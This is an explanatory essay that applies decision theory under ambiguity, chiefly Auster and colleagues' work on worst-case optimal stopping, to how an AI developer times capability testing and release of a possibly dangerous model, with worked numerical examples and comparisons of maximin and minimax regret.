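Between the first day of testing and the planned release date, nobody in the company has changed sides in the dispute over the model's danger. The evidence has surprised no one, since the plan already assumed that testing would find no problems.

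The change comes from the money already spent. On the first day, the worst-case tester weighs 4.1 months of testing costs on a safe model against the chance of missing a danger, and the two balance. By the planned release date, those costs have already been spent, so the tester weighs only the possible danger. Past costs add the same amount to every remaining option, so ignoring them doesn't change what a single-prior tester chooses, but it can change the worst-case tester's decision because those costs helped determine which prior was least favourable.

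Epstein and Ji describe the same problem in terms of priors. At the outset, a single worst-case prior determines the whole plan. But when the tester updates each prior separately and later looks for the worst case again, a different prior can be the worst. In the wide set, the worst case changes from the prior that began at 24 percent to the one that began at 50 percent.

Auster and colleagues suggest that worst-case planning could be another explanation for what looks like the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already put into it. This would be an unusual version of the fallacy, because the tester continues as a result of ignoring what they have already put in.

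The delay can become very long if the set includes a very high prior probability of danger. If the wide set is extended to run from 1 to 99 percent, the best committed plan is still 4.1 months, because the set still contains the peak. But the naive tester goes on for 9.9 months, until the prior that started at 99 percent has fallen to 0.5. A tester with only the 99 percent prior would have withheld the model on the first day. If the set ran from 0 to 100 percent, clean testing would never move either end, and the naive tester would always be 4.1 months from release.

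### Testing time and the true probability of danger

Testing should be short when danger is unlikely, but disagreement can weaken that link. Proposition 3 in Auster and colleagues compares expected testing times for sets of different widths, where the midpoint of the tester's set in log-odds is the true probability of danger, θ. Below some value of θ, a wider set makes testing longer, and expected testing time rises less steeply with θ. Above that value, a wider set makes testing shorter, because a sophisticated tester with a wide enough set sometimes stops early.

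As θ falls, a single-prior tester with an accurate prior is less likely to end testing early by exposing a danger, which lengthens testing on average. But the tester also starts closer to the release threshold and so plans a shorter search. At low probabilities the second effect is stronger. In the running example, expected testing time falls from 2.9 months when θ is 10 percent to 0.7 months when it is 1 percent.

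With a set as wide as the modest one, expected testing lasts 3.6 months when the true probability is 10 percent and 1.5 months when it is 1 percent. Disagreement of that size adds about a quarter to expected testing in the first case and doubles it in the second. Expected testing still falls by 2.1 months between the two probabilities, compared with 2.2 months without disagreement, so modest disagreement hardly changes how much testing time depends on the true probability. It mainly adds a few weeks at every probability, which is proportionally the largest increase for the models least likely to be dangerous.

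The flattening becomes severe only when disagreement is extreme. If the set runs from 0 to 100 percent, no prior is ruled out. The set is then the same whatever θ is, so the sophisticated tester's behaviour cannot depend on θ. In the running example, this tester keeps testing and releases at random, at a constant rate of about 7 percent a month. Only the first of the two effects is left, so testing takes longer on average when the model is less likely to be dangerous. Expected testing time is 7.5 months if θ is 50 percent and 14 months if it is 1 percent.

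### Excessive by whose standard?

Auster and colleagues write in the abstract of their published paper that the worst-case tester tends to "experiment excessively when facing modest uncertainty". They mean excessively compared with a Bayesian, who needs a prior, and the company cannot agree on one.

For the modest set, under the midpoint prior of 10.3 percent, the extra 0.78 months of testing add 0.035 to the expected loss from testing and reduce the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model by 0.024. The net loss is about 0.011, equivalent to roughly a week of testing. Under the 20 percent prior, the same extra testing adds 0.031 and saves 0.047, so it is worth doing. The break-even prior is about 14 percent, which is inside the set, so calling the extra testing excessive means taking a side in the dispute that led to it.

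Even if one accepts an average as the benchmark, the size of the overrun depends on which average one uses. For the wide set, the overrun is 2.3 months against the log-odds midpoint but 1.1 months, about half as much, against the ordinary mean.

Proposition 3 avoids this difficulty by assuming that the true probability is at the midpoint of the set. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of disagreement, and it would let an analyst who knew the true probability calculate exactly how much testing was wasted, but a release committee does not know it. If the true probability is nearer the top of the set, the midpoint tester is the one who makes the mistake, by releasing too soon.

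The paper's second standard needs no outside prior. Auster and colleagues write that later selves experiment "excessively from the perspective of the original self", and this criticism is much harder to dismiss for the wide set. On the first day, the tester's own set and rule give a worst-case expected loss of 0.21 for releasing at 4.1 months and 0.26 for releasing at 5.3 months. The naive tester still releases at 5.3 months, although it has learned nothing that it did not allow for at the start.

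The tester at month four knows more than the tester on day one, so arguably the later tester should have the final say. Epstein and Ji accept that people should reconsider a plan after a real surprise, but this plan already accounted for clean tests. They also doubt that anyone should recommend a rule that produces inconsistent plans to a person who cannot commit to a plan. This criticism of the naive tester seems right, though it applies less to a company that can bind itself in advance, for instance through a written framework.

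By this second standard, the modest set's extra testing is not excessive. The highest prior is the worst case throughout, so a tester who plans on the first day to release at 3.9 months still wants to release then when the time comes. A colleague whose prior is 10 percent may find the last three weeks wasteful, but that is because they disagree about the prior, not because the tester has failed to follow the plan.

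## Why it can also end testing early and at random

On the first day of testing, a naive tester with the wide set of priors, 1 to 50 percent, plans to release after 4.1 clean months but doesn't release until 5.3 months. A sophisticated tester knows they won't stop at 4.1 months even if they plan to, so they compare releasing today with the longer testing that would follow, and sometimes they release today.

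Auster and colleagues also show that when disagreement is wide, a worst-case tester who foresees the delay may stop early, on a random date. The tester then takes whichever action would be favoured by finding nothing. In a capability test that action is release, so a developer who plans for the worst may release a possibly dangerous model sooner than a single-prior tester would.

### A game against one's later self

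Economists model this kind of foresight by treating one decision maker as a series of selves, one for each moment. Each self controls only its own moment and takes the choices of later selves as given. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* traces the approach to work by Strotz, Pollak, and Peleg and Yaari on people whose preferences change over time. If there is a last possible date, the problem can be solved by working backward from it. The last self has to stop, and each earlier self stops only if stopping now is better than the outcome of the later selves' choices.

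Testing in continuous time has no last date and no next-to-last moment, and economists have no generally accepted definition of the solution for that case. The obvious definition, that no self gains by changing its own action, is too permissive. Stopping at every moment would qualify, because a self who kept testing would get only an instant before the next self stopped, and an instant of testing has no chance of finding anything. Auster and colleagues rule out such cases by letting each self control a short period and then shrinking that period to zero. This leaves exactly one equilibrium at the running example's costs.

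Each self also faces an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the prior in the set that gives the tester's action the highest expected loss. In an equilibrium, the tester's action is the best one under that prior.

### Working back from release

Theorem 1 in the paper divides the possible sets of priors into five regions. The table applies the theorem to sets with the same Δ of 4.6 as the wide set, using the running example's losses. The first row is the end of testing, and each later row is an earlier stage with higher priors.

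| Highest prior | Lowest prior | What the tester does | Worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Below 0.005% | Releases | Highest |
| 0.5% to 24% | 0.005% to 0.32% | Tests | Highest |
| 24% to 76% | 0.32% to 3.1% | Tests, with a small chance of release at any moment | In between |
| 76% to 99.9% | 3.1% to 89% | Tests | Lowest |
| Above 99.9% | Above 89% | Withholds | Lowest |

The first two rows are the overlong testing described earlier.

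When the highest prior is at 24 percent, 4.1 months of testing remain, and every prior in the set gives the same expected loss of 0.21. Slightly earlier, more testing remains, so the lowest prior gives the highest expected loss.

At that stage, the tester's choice depends on the lowest prior. Releasing at once has an expected loss of 10 times the prior, while testing has an expected loss of about 0.21. The tester therefore keeps testing if the lowest prior is above 2.1 percent. If it is below 2.1 percent, release looks better under that prior, and random release begins. A set that runs from 2.1 to 24 percent has a Δ of 2.7, which means the tester randomises only if the odds at the two ends differ by a factor of more than about 15. The modest set has a Δ of 1.56, so it is too narrow for the tester to randomise.

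In the fourth row, the lowest prior is high enough to favour testing again. In the last row, it is so high that the tester withholds the model immediately. The worst-case tester gives up on testing when the lowest prior reaches 89 percent, while a single-prior tester would give up only at 92 percent. Testing is worth less to the worst-case tester, who knows that later selves will handle the testing badly.

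The theorem also depends on the penalty for testing being small. If the penalty for a month of testing were more than about 0.083 in the running example, a tester with a wide enough set would skip the testing in the fourth row and choose at random between release and withholding.

### Why a small chance of release is stable

The wide set starts in the third row, where its highest prior is 50 percent. If the tester is certain to keep testing for the full 5.3 months, the worst case is the 1 percent prior, under which testing has an expected loss of 0.26. Releasing today has an expected loss of only 0.10 under that prior, so the tester should release.

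But if the tester is certain to release today, the worst case becomes the 50 percent prior. Under that prior, releasing has an expected loss of 5, so the tester should test. Whichever course the tester is certain to take, the other is better under the prior that becomes the worst case.

A small chance of release avoids this problem. It shortens the search on average, which helps if the model is safe, but it occasionally releases a dangerous model. At the right rate, these two effects make the expected loss the same whether the model is safe or dangerous. The expected loss is then the same under every prior, so nature cannot increase it by switching.

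The rate follows from a short calculation. Let W be the expected loss still to come, which has to be the same in both states, and let ν be the rate of release per month. If the model is safe, a release ends the loss, so W falls over time at the rate

c − νW.

If the model is dangerous, exposure ends the loss but a release adds H, so W falls at the rate

c + νH − (λ + ν)W.

For W to stay equal in the two states, these expressions must be equal, which gives

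ν = λW/H.

Now let s be the number of clean months left until random release ends, when the highest prior reaches 24 percent. Substituting the rate into either expression gives a differential equation for the loss:

dW/ds = c − λW²/H.

With the running example's numbers, W is 0.207 when s is 0. For the wide set, s starts at 1.15 months, and solving the equation gives a W of 0.258 on the first day. The release rate therefore starts at 2.6 percent a month and falls to 2.1 percent, because the search the tester is trying to avoid gets shorter. Over the 1.15 months of clean testing, the chance of release is 2.6 percent. If the tester doesn't release the model in that time, testing continues to 5.3 months, as it would with a naive tester.

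A release in the first three weeks is too early under every prior in the wide set. Even the least worried colleague, with a prior of 1 percent, would test for 0.7 months if in charge throughout, and a tester with a single prior at the set's midpoint would wait 3.0 months. Such an early release makes sense only to someone who expects the company to test for too long if it doesn't release now.

### Total ignorance

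The equation also implies that as the set of priors widens, W rises toward √(cH/λ), the level at which dW/ds is zero. In the running example, this level is 0.71. Proposition 1 in Auster and colleagues covers the limiting case, where the tester rules out no prior and the set runs from 0 to 100 percent. Clean testing never moves this set, so the tester releases at a constant rate.

The rate can be found without the differential equation. If the model is safe, the tester searches for 1/ν months on average and loses c/ν. If it is dangerous, the search ends after 1/(λ + ν) months on average, and the chance that it ends in release is ν/(λ + ν). Setting the two expected losses equal gives

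c/ν = (c + νH)/(λ + ν),

which simplifies to

ν = √(λc/H).

In the running example this is √0.005, or 7.1 percent a month. A dangerous model would have a 6.6 percent chance of being released before testing exposed it.

Because of the square root, this tester responds only weakly to the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model were 100 times as harmful, the monthly chance of release would fall only by a factor of 10. A company that treated every probability of danger as defensible would get little guidance from the rule except to keep drawing lots.

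### Wider disagreement spreads out release dates

Proposition 4 in Auster and colleagues compares two testers, one of whom has a set of priors that contains the other's. If the burden of testing is low enough, as it is in the running example, the tester with the larger set is at least as likely to have stopped by any date up to some cutoff, and at most as likely to have stopped by any later date. More disagreement therefore makes both very early and very late stopping more likely.

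| Priors | Period of random release | Chance of release in that period | Release date otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% only | None | None | 3.0 months |
| 1% to 50% | First 1.15 months | 2.6% | 5.3 months |
| 1% to 99% | First 5.7 months | 17% | 9.9 months |

The chances in the table assume that testing finds no problems. Auster and colleagues prove the result by showing that at every moment before the smaller set's last release date, the tester with the larger set releases at least as fast.

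For the wide set, the late releases matter far more than the early ones. Testing stops early and at random for about one safe model in 38, and the other 37 wait too long. On average, a safe model waits 5.2 months, barely less than under the naive plan and over two months longer than at the midpoint prior.

### What foresight is worth

Only a tester who foresees that their current plan may not hold can stop early. A naive tester always believes the plan will hold, so they never do. Both have the same latest possible release date, so foresight can only make release earlier.

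In the running example with the wide set, the sophisticated plan does worse than the naive plan if the prior probability that the model is dangerous is above about 4 percent. The naive plan has an expected loss of 0.265 if the model is safe and 0.100 if it is dangerous, while the sophisticated plan has an expected loss of 0.258 in both cases. Foresight therefore lowers the expected loss by less than 0.01 if the model is safe but raises it by about 0.16 if the model is dangerous. It also raises the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 0.5 to 2.1 percent.

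The sophisticated tester still follows the worst-case rule correctly. Under that rule, only a plan's highest expected loss across the set matters, and the naive plan's is 0.263, slightly more than the sophisticated plan's 0.258. But a release committee that saw all four numbers would have good reason to prefer the naive plan.

Being bound to the original plan would help a tester much more than random release does. A tester who could be held to the original date of 4.1 months would have an expected loss of 0.21 in both states, with no lottery. Testers resort to random release only because nothing makes the original plan binding.

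Real companies are probably between naive and sophisticated. Auster and colleagues leave open the case of a tester who thinks about later choices only at certain moments and otherwise follows the naive plan. A company that reviews its testing schedule once a quarter might behave like this. With the wide set, the whole period of random release would fall between two reviews.

### Does a coin toss remove ambiguity?

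The equilibrium also assumes that randomising protects the tester, just as tossing a fair coin to choose a colour protects someone betting on a draw from Ellsberg's unknown urn. Howard Raiffa proposed the coin toss in a 1961 reply to Ellsberg.

Saito's *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (2014) describes two ways to evaluate this toss. Raiffa evaluates it separately for each colour of ball and finds a one-half chance of winning each time. The other way is to evaluate it for each side of the coin. After heads the player has a bet on one colour from the unknown urn, and after tails a bet on the other. Both bets are as ambiguous as before, so on this view the toss achieves nothing. Saito considers both views legitimate and builds a model in which a number between 0 and 1 represents how strongly a person believes that randomising removes the uncertainty.

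Other theorists disagree about how much protection randomising gives. In Ke and Zhang's model (*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2020), it removes only part of the ambiguity, because some of the odds are settled before the person acts and the rest afterwards. In Akita and Nakamura's model (*Randomization and ambiguity perception*, 2025), a person can dislike a lottery held before the uncertain event. Suppose someone can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing and knows little about either city. If they toss a coin to choose, they have to worry about both cities but still end up betting on only one, so they dislike the toss.

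Auster and colleagues side with Raiffa by assuming that the prior can't change in response to the lottery's outcome. This seems the better assumption for a capability test. Saito notes that the pessimistic view makes more sense if the ball is drawn after the toss, but a trained model already has or lacks the hazardous capability before anyone draws lots about its release.

It is harder to see why the tester would obey the draw. Suppose the lottery comes up "release" on the first day. If the tester then considers the worst case again, which is the 50 percent prior, release has an expected loss of 5, while ignoring the draw and continuing to test has an expected loss of 0.26. The tester would want to draw again after every result that called for release. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) lists this endless redrawing among the reasons people might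 not use Raiffa's hedge. A tester who cannot stick to a release date needs some way to stick to the result of a lottery, which is arguably harder.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people want the hedge when someone else carries it out. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mix. Some could also choose a coin toss between green and yellow, which the experimenter would carry out after drawing the balls. The toss gave a 50 percent chance of winning, compared with 49 percent for white. Even so, 37 percent chose white and only 26 percent chose the toss. Among participants who had first watched two short videos on the toss, one explaining Raiffa's argument, 23 percent chose white and 55 percent chose the toss.

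Many people therefore understand the hedge once someone explains it, but few seem to think of it themselves. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, found something similar with bags of coloured chips. When participants made a single choice, about half showed strict aversion to the unknown bag. When they made several choices and a die roll determined which one counted, only 25 to 29 percent did, apparently because many treated the die as a hedge. Rolling the die before or after the chips were drawn made no difference, contrary to what the pessimistic view would predict. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after participants had chosen, which should have made a mental coin toss useless. Behaviour didn't change, which suggests that participants had not been tossing mental coins before.

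### Early stopping without a lottery

A tester who can't randomise, or doesn't believe that randomising helps, may still stop early. Proposition 2 in Auster and colleagues shows that when the two mistakes are equally bad, testing is cheap and disagreement is wide enough, this tester stops with certainty at one particular point but would keep testing just before or just after it.

Working backward explains this seemingly odd pattern. As the tester considers earlier moments, the remaining search gets longer and its worst-case loss grows. Eventually that loss equals the worst-case loss from stopping at once, so the tester stops there. Someone who starts shortly before that point is willing to test because they know the search will soon end, and someone who somehow got past it would find further testing worthwhile again.

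In the running example, this early stop almost disappears. On the first day with the wide set, the worst-case expected loss is 0.26 from testing, 5 from release and 0.99 from withholding, so a tester who can't randomise tests for the full 5.3 months. Testing would have to take about 20 months for its loss to match the loss from withholding a safe model. It would take that long only if the highest prior in the set gave the model less than one chance in two million of being safe. Even then the tester would withhold the model, because releasing a dangerous one is so much worse. With these losses, only a tester who uses the lottery would release the model early.

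### What a random release could mean in a company

In the equilibrium, read literally, the wide-set developer holds a draw each day for about five weeks, with roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of release on the first day. A release committee seems unlikely to do this, since it would have to explain to regulators, and perhaps to victims, that it had released a model because of a random draw. The committee would also find it easy to overrule the draw during the first three weeks, when every member would prefer well-run testing to continue.

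More plausibly, the release date only looks random from outside. It might depend on who attends a meeting, how persuasive one manager is that week, or when a rival launches. Outsiders who can't observe these causes would see some companies release early and others test for months, despite similar test results.

Some evidence suggests that variable choices usually don't come from a wish to randomise. In an experiment by Adeney, preregistered in June 2025, fewer than 15 percent of observations fitted a preference for mixing options, while about 75 percent fitted choices that vary by chance. The experiment used known odds, so it doesn't test ambiguity directly, but it is a reason not to infer a deliberate hedge from erratic release dates.

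Accidental unpredictability also may not protect the company as a lottery would. The calculation of ν assumes that a dangerous model is as likely to be released early as a safe one that has tested equally clean. A die roll meets that condition, but commercial pressure may not, because a more capable model is both more valuable to launch and more likely to have a hazardous capability. If pressure to launch causes the early releases, dangerous models will be released early more often than safe ones, and the expected losses in the two states will no longer balance.

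## How the cost of each mistake changes the prediction

The running example measures every loss relative to the best possible outcome, so withholding a safe model counts as a loss of 1. Many people would instead value withholding at zero, whether the model was dangerous or safe, because nothing happens. Switching to this measure doesn't change a single-prior tester's choices, but a worst-case tester chooses differently and no longer releases at random.

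### The payoff condition

Auster and colleagues assume that withholding is the better action if the model is dangerous and release is the better action if it is safe. They also assume that releasing a safe model has a better outcome than releasing a dangerous one, which is hard to dispute, and that withholding a dangerous model has a better outcome than withholding a safe one, which is much less obvious.

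This payoff condition fits one of their examples, a theorist trying to prove a theorem. A theorist who gives up and declares the theorem false looks clever if it is false and foolish if it is true. But if an AI model is shelved, people may never find out whether it was dangerous.

If the condition fails, the worst-case tester behaves exactly like a single-prior tester with the highest prior in the set, according to the paper's first footnote. That prior is always the worst case, so the tester has no reason to stop at random.

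The footnote gives no proof, but a short one can be built from the convexity that Auster and colleagues use in their online appendix. Suppose withholding is worth 0 in both states, and let V(p) be the highest expected payoff a single-prior tester with prior p can get.

- V is convex, which means that its slope never decreases as p rises. Any one plan's expected payoff is a straight line in p, running from its payoff if the model is safe to its payoff if the model is dangerous. V follows whichever line is highest at each p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.
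- V is never below 0, because the tester can always withhold at once.
- V is exactly 0 at p = 1, because nobody can do better than withhold a model that is certainly dangerous.

If V rose anywhere, it would keep rising until p = 1, because it is convex. V is 0 at p = 1, so it would have to be below 0 where the rise began, which is impossible. V therefore never rises with p, and the highest prior always gives the lowest value.

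The tester's plan must also have its own worst case at the highest prior. The plan that is best under that prior does, because its line is at or above 0 there and at or below 0 at p = 1. The line therefore cannot slope upward, so the plan does at least as well under every lower prior. No other plan has a better worst case, since none does better under the highest prior. Clean testing keeps the priors in the same order, so the same reasoning holds at every later date.

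The proof also covers a dangerous model that does harm even when it is withheld, for example because someone steals it. If withholding a dangerous model causes a loss of S and withholding a safe one causes no loss, V ends at −S, its lowest value, and still cannot rise.

### Absolute payoffs and regret

The two descriptions of the running example look like this as payoffs, before subtracting the cost of testing.

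| | Regret payoff if safe | Regret payoff if dangerous | Absolute payoff if safe | Absolute payoff if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Withhold | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, defines regret as the shortfall from the best action available in the true state. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) expresses regret for a choice between two actions as the probability of choosing the wrong one times the loss from doing so. For example, if the model is dangerous, the three-month plan for the midpoint of the wide set has a 5 percent chance of missing the danger, which would mean a loss of 10. That contributes 0.5 to the plan's regret, and the loss from testing adds about 0.05.

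The absolute payoffs equal the regret payoffs, except that they are 1 higher in the safe state, whatever the tester does. For a tester with prior probability p of danger, this adds 1 − p to the expected payoff of every plan, so their ranking stays the same. For a worst-case tester, the extra 1 can change which prior is least favourable.

Statisticians call the worst-case rule maximin when they apply it to absolute payoffs and minimax regret when they apply it to regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. According to Manski, one such case is when the best achievable result is equally good in every state. The running example fits this case because the correct action loses nothing in either state, so its worst-case tester is also minimising regret.

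The table applies both sets of payoffs to the running example, with a sophisticated tester.

| Prior set | Absolute payoffs | Regret payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | Test for up to 3.9 months | Test for up to 3.9 months |
| 1% to 50% | Test for up to 5.3 months | Test for up to 5.3 months, with a 2.6% chance of random release along the way |
| 1% to 99% | Withhold without testing | Test for up to 9.9 months, with a 17% chance of random release along the way |
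| 0% to 100% | Withhold without testing | Test until a random release, at 7.1% a month |

Overlong testing still occurs with absolute payoffs, but premature stopping takes a different form. A tester whose highest prior is 99 percent shelves the model on the first day, even though a tester with the midpoint prior of 50 percent would test it for up to 5.3 months.

As Manski recounts, Leonard Savage objected to maximin in 1951, calling it "ultrapessimistic" because it could lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a general version of this point for a policymaker choosing between a new policy and the status quo. If the status quo's worst result overall is no worse than its worst result among the states where keeping it is the right choice, then keeping it whatever the data show is a maximin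 rule.

That theorem isn't about capability tests, but its reasoning applies to them if withholding the model is the status quo. With absolute payoffs, withholding is always worth 0, so the condition holds, and a tester who doesn't rule out any prior can do no better than to withhold the model without testing it. With regret payoffs, withholding is worth −1 at worst, and only when it is the wrong choice, so the condition fails and evidence can affect the decision.

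Minimax regret does not completely solve the problem. Sadler (2015) notes in *Minimax and the value of information* that Giovanni Parmigiani later suggested it has the same flaw. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* reviews the debate and concludes that the flaw is more pressing for maximin in realistic decisions.

Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954, which Manski also describes. Under minimax regret, an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose a developer with the modest set has to decide today and cannot draw lots. The largest expected regret is 0.95 from withholding and 2 from release, so the developer withholds. Now suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, which would bring a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Publishing has a largest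 expected regret of 20, so the developer would not choose it. But it raises the best achievable result for a safe model from 1 to 10. The largest expected regret becomes 9.5 from withholding and 9.2 from ordinary release, so the developer releases.

Manski replies that violating this axiom is not a fault in itself and that only the effect on welfare matters. That is fair in the abstract, but a release committee may still be uncomfortable if its decision depends on whether someone has proposed a reckless option. With absolute payoffs, the developer withholds the model in both cases.

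### How much regret the switch needs

A developer might take a position between absolute and regret payoffs, treating a withheld safe model as a loss smaller than the full benefit forgone. Let g be the payoff from withholding a dangerous model minus the payoff from withholding a safe one. With absolute payoffs g is 0, and with regret payoffs it is B, which is 1 in the running example.

Auster and colleagues do not calculate the value of g at which the worst case starts to switch, but it is easy to find for the wide set. Testing for up to 5.3 months loses 0.16 more if the model is safe than if it is dangerous, so the lowest prior is the worst case on the first day. Reducing g from 1 improves every plan by 1 − g in the safe state. Once g falls below about 0.84, that improvement exceeds 0.16, so the dangerous state is worse throughout and the tester acts like one with a single prior of 50 percent.

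The switch therefore happens only if g is above about 0.84. A developer who counts only half of the forgone benefit as a loss would behave as the absolute payoffs predict. The prediction of random release with the wide set assumes that the developer treats the benefits lost by withholding a safe model almost as seriously as an equal harm. The prediction of overlong testing doesn't require this assumption.

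### When release could be catastrophic

In the running example, H is ten times B, but for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, H may be thousands of times B. A single-prior tester tests for longer when H is larger, but the testing time grows slowly. Each tenfold increase in H adds 2.3 months in the running example, so a tester with a 50 percent prior would test for up to 9.9 months if H were 1,000.

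For a worst-case tester with regret payoffs and a very wide set, a larger H can instead end testing altogether. The reason is clearest for a tester who rules out no prior and can hedge in two ways. One is to keep testing with a small constant chance of release, which has an expected loss of √(cH/λ) in both states. The other is to draw lots immediately between release and withholding. If the chance of release is r, the expected loss is rH for a dangerous model and (1 − r)B for a safe one. These are equal when

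r = B/(H + B),

and both are then HB/(H + B). Testing is the better hedge only if √(cH/λ) is smaller than this, which means that

c < λHB²/(H + B)².

The limit is the lower of the two cost thresholds in Theorem 1 of Auster and colleagues, written with the running example's losses. As H grows, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/H. The upper threshold, beyond which no single-prior tester would test, hardly changes.

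| H | Lower cost threshold per month | Upper cost threshold per month | Chance of release if the tester draws lots at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.91 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.99 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |

In the running example, testing costs 0.05 a month, which is above the lower threshold once H exceeds about 18, so the square-root formula for the release rate under total ignorance no longer applies. When H is 1,000, following the formula would give an expected loss of 7.1, while immediately choosing at random between releasing and shelving the model gives an expected loss of just under 1. A tester who ruled out no prior would therefore skip testing and shelve the model with a probability of 1,000 in 1,001.

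This is nearly the same as the best choice under absolute payoffs, which is to shelve the model every time. So when the harm would be catastrophic and the tester is totally ignorant of the danger, it makes almost no practical difference which kind of payoff is used. The expected harm that the tester accepts from the lottery, rH, is always less than B, however large H becomes.

A tester who rules out some priors skips the tests only if the remaining priors span a very wide range. Suppose H is 1,000 and a month of testing costs 0.1, a tenth of the benefit from releasing a safe model. Solving the equations behind the theorem shows that the tester draws lots at once if the priors run from below 0.1 percent to above about 69 percent. That is a Δ of at least 7.7, compared with 5.3 for the middle half of the outbreak forecasts. If a month costs 0.05, the highest prior must be above 99.99 percent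 and Δ about 17. The prediction that testers skip the tests therefore applies when testing is slow and expensive or disagreement is extreme.

The wide set, from 1 to 50 percent, falls well short of this. With H raised to 1,000 and a cost of 0.05, its worst-case tester no longer releases early at random but still tests for up to 9.9 months. Under the lowest prior, immediate release has an expected loss of 10 and testing has one of about 0.5, so the tester has no reason to stop early and release.

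The theory's prediction is also less firm between the two cost thresholds, because the game between the tester's selves has equilibria other than the one Auster and colleagues describe. In some of these, the tester stops at once because each self expects the next one to stop. With the wide set and H at 1,000, stopping would mean withholding the model. Auster and colleagues regard these equilibria as implausible, since every self would be worse off in them. That argument is persuasive for a single person but weaker for a company, where different people make the later decisions and may well expect one another to shelve the model.

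The prediction of early random release therefore applies mainly to moderate harms. If the possible harm is catastrophic, a worst-case tester who stops prematurely will probably leave the model untested and unreleased.

### Whose losses count

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models drug approval, where the parties' payoffs differ. A company pays for research, and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. Rejection is worth zero to both, whether the drug is good or bad. Approval brings the company a fixed benefit in either case, while the regulator gains if the drug is good and loses if it is bad.

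The company and the regulator in that model share a single prior, so setting the payoff from rejection to zero does no harm. If they had a set of priors and planned for the worst, that choice would matter a great deal. The regulator's payoffs don't meet the payoff condition, and a regulator with these payoffs that planned for the worst would consistently follow its highest prior and never approve at random. The company fails an even more basic assumption, because it prefers approval even when the drug is bad. It values research only as a way to persuade the regulator.

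Unlike this company, an AI developer usually makes the release decision itself and bears some of the harm from a dangerous model through lawsuits, lost customers and its staff's guilt. Its payoffs are therefore closer to the regulator's, though H may be smaller. But a shelved model earns no revenue whether or not it is dangerous, so g is positive only if something other than revenue makes the developer better off when its caution turns out to be justified.

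If a rival releases a similar model, withholding benefits a developer more when the model is dangerous, as the condition requires. If the rival's model causes a disaster, the developer that held back gains a reputation for good judgement. If nothing goes wrong, that developer has lost customers for no visible reason, and its managers have to explain why.

For the public, the same rival has the opposite effect. If two similar models share a hazardous capability, one company's restraint leaves the public exposed to the other's release. Withholding is then worth less to the public when the model is dangerous, and the condition fails. If instead the rival's model is less safe and customers will turn to it whenever the developer withholds, the public suffers the same harm in both states, so g is unchanged. But releasing a safe model would have prevented that harm, so it counts toward B, even before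 including any effect on how fast the companies race.

Theft also weakens the condition. A withheld model stays on the developer's computers, and its theft is worse for everyone if the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer counts the whole forgone benefit as a loss, but also sees a 2 percent chance that thieves take a withheld dangerous model and cause the harm of 10. Withholding a dangerous model then has an expected loss of 0.2, which lowers g to 0.8. With the wide set, this makes the highest prior the worst case throughout, so the developer never releases at random. A pure regret calculation would leave out the theft, because the developer would suffer that loss even after making the best available choice.

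Worst-case planning (maximin) may be of little help when the public can be harmed whatever the developer does. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* points out that if both the new policy and the status quo can be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically approves every decision rule. It would likewise not help an AI developer choose if the developer could not rule out that a withheld dangerous model was certain to leak and do as much damage as a released one.

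Lost benefits are the hardest item to place. If a developer shelves a model, the patients a safe model would have helped end up in the same situation whether the model was safe or dangerous. Shelving a safe model is worse for them only when compared with what might have been. That comparison seems legitimate for a public body that has to answer for treatments and discoveries it delayed, but such losses are easy to overlook. Henry and Ottaviani recount two reforms that followed harm from drugs that had reached patients. Congress strengthened the US Food and Drug Administration in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed some 106 people, and again in 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad.

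Henry and Ottaviani also show how ignoring lost benefits can make a regulator's standard too strict for society as a whole. This can happen when research is expensive or delay does enough harm, because their regulator neither pays for research nor shares the company's gain from approval. Their benchmark for society is a single decision maker whose payoff is the sum of the regulator's and the company's payoffs. This adds the company's benefits to B, but rejection is still worth zero in both states, so even a planner who counts everyone's gains has no reason for a positive g without also counting regret.

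If a company keeps a set of priors instead of averaging its staff's priors, its decision can depend on whether it counts a shelved model as zero or as a loss. Its safety staff may count it as zero and its product staff as a loss, so they could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to go on testing. Averaging the priors avoids this problem because the average leads to the same decision under either description.

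## What capability tests can and cannot show

The running example assumes that a single finding proves a model dangerous, and that testing eventually exposes every dangerous model, at a known rate λ. A finding is close to proof for some capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, but far from it for others, such as helping a novice in a laboratory. The known rate is harder to defend. If testing never exposes some dangerous models, colleagues who start from different priors may still disagree no matter how long testing finds nothing.

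### When one finding is not proof

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, runs simulated attacks on whole computer networks, one of which has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. A simulated network is not a real one, but this result is strong enough evidence that what anyone believed before the test matters little.

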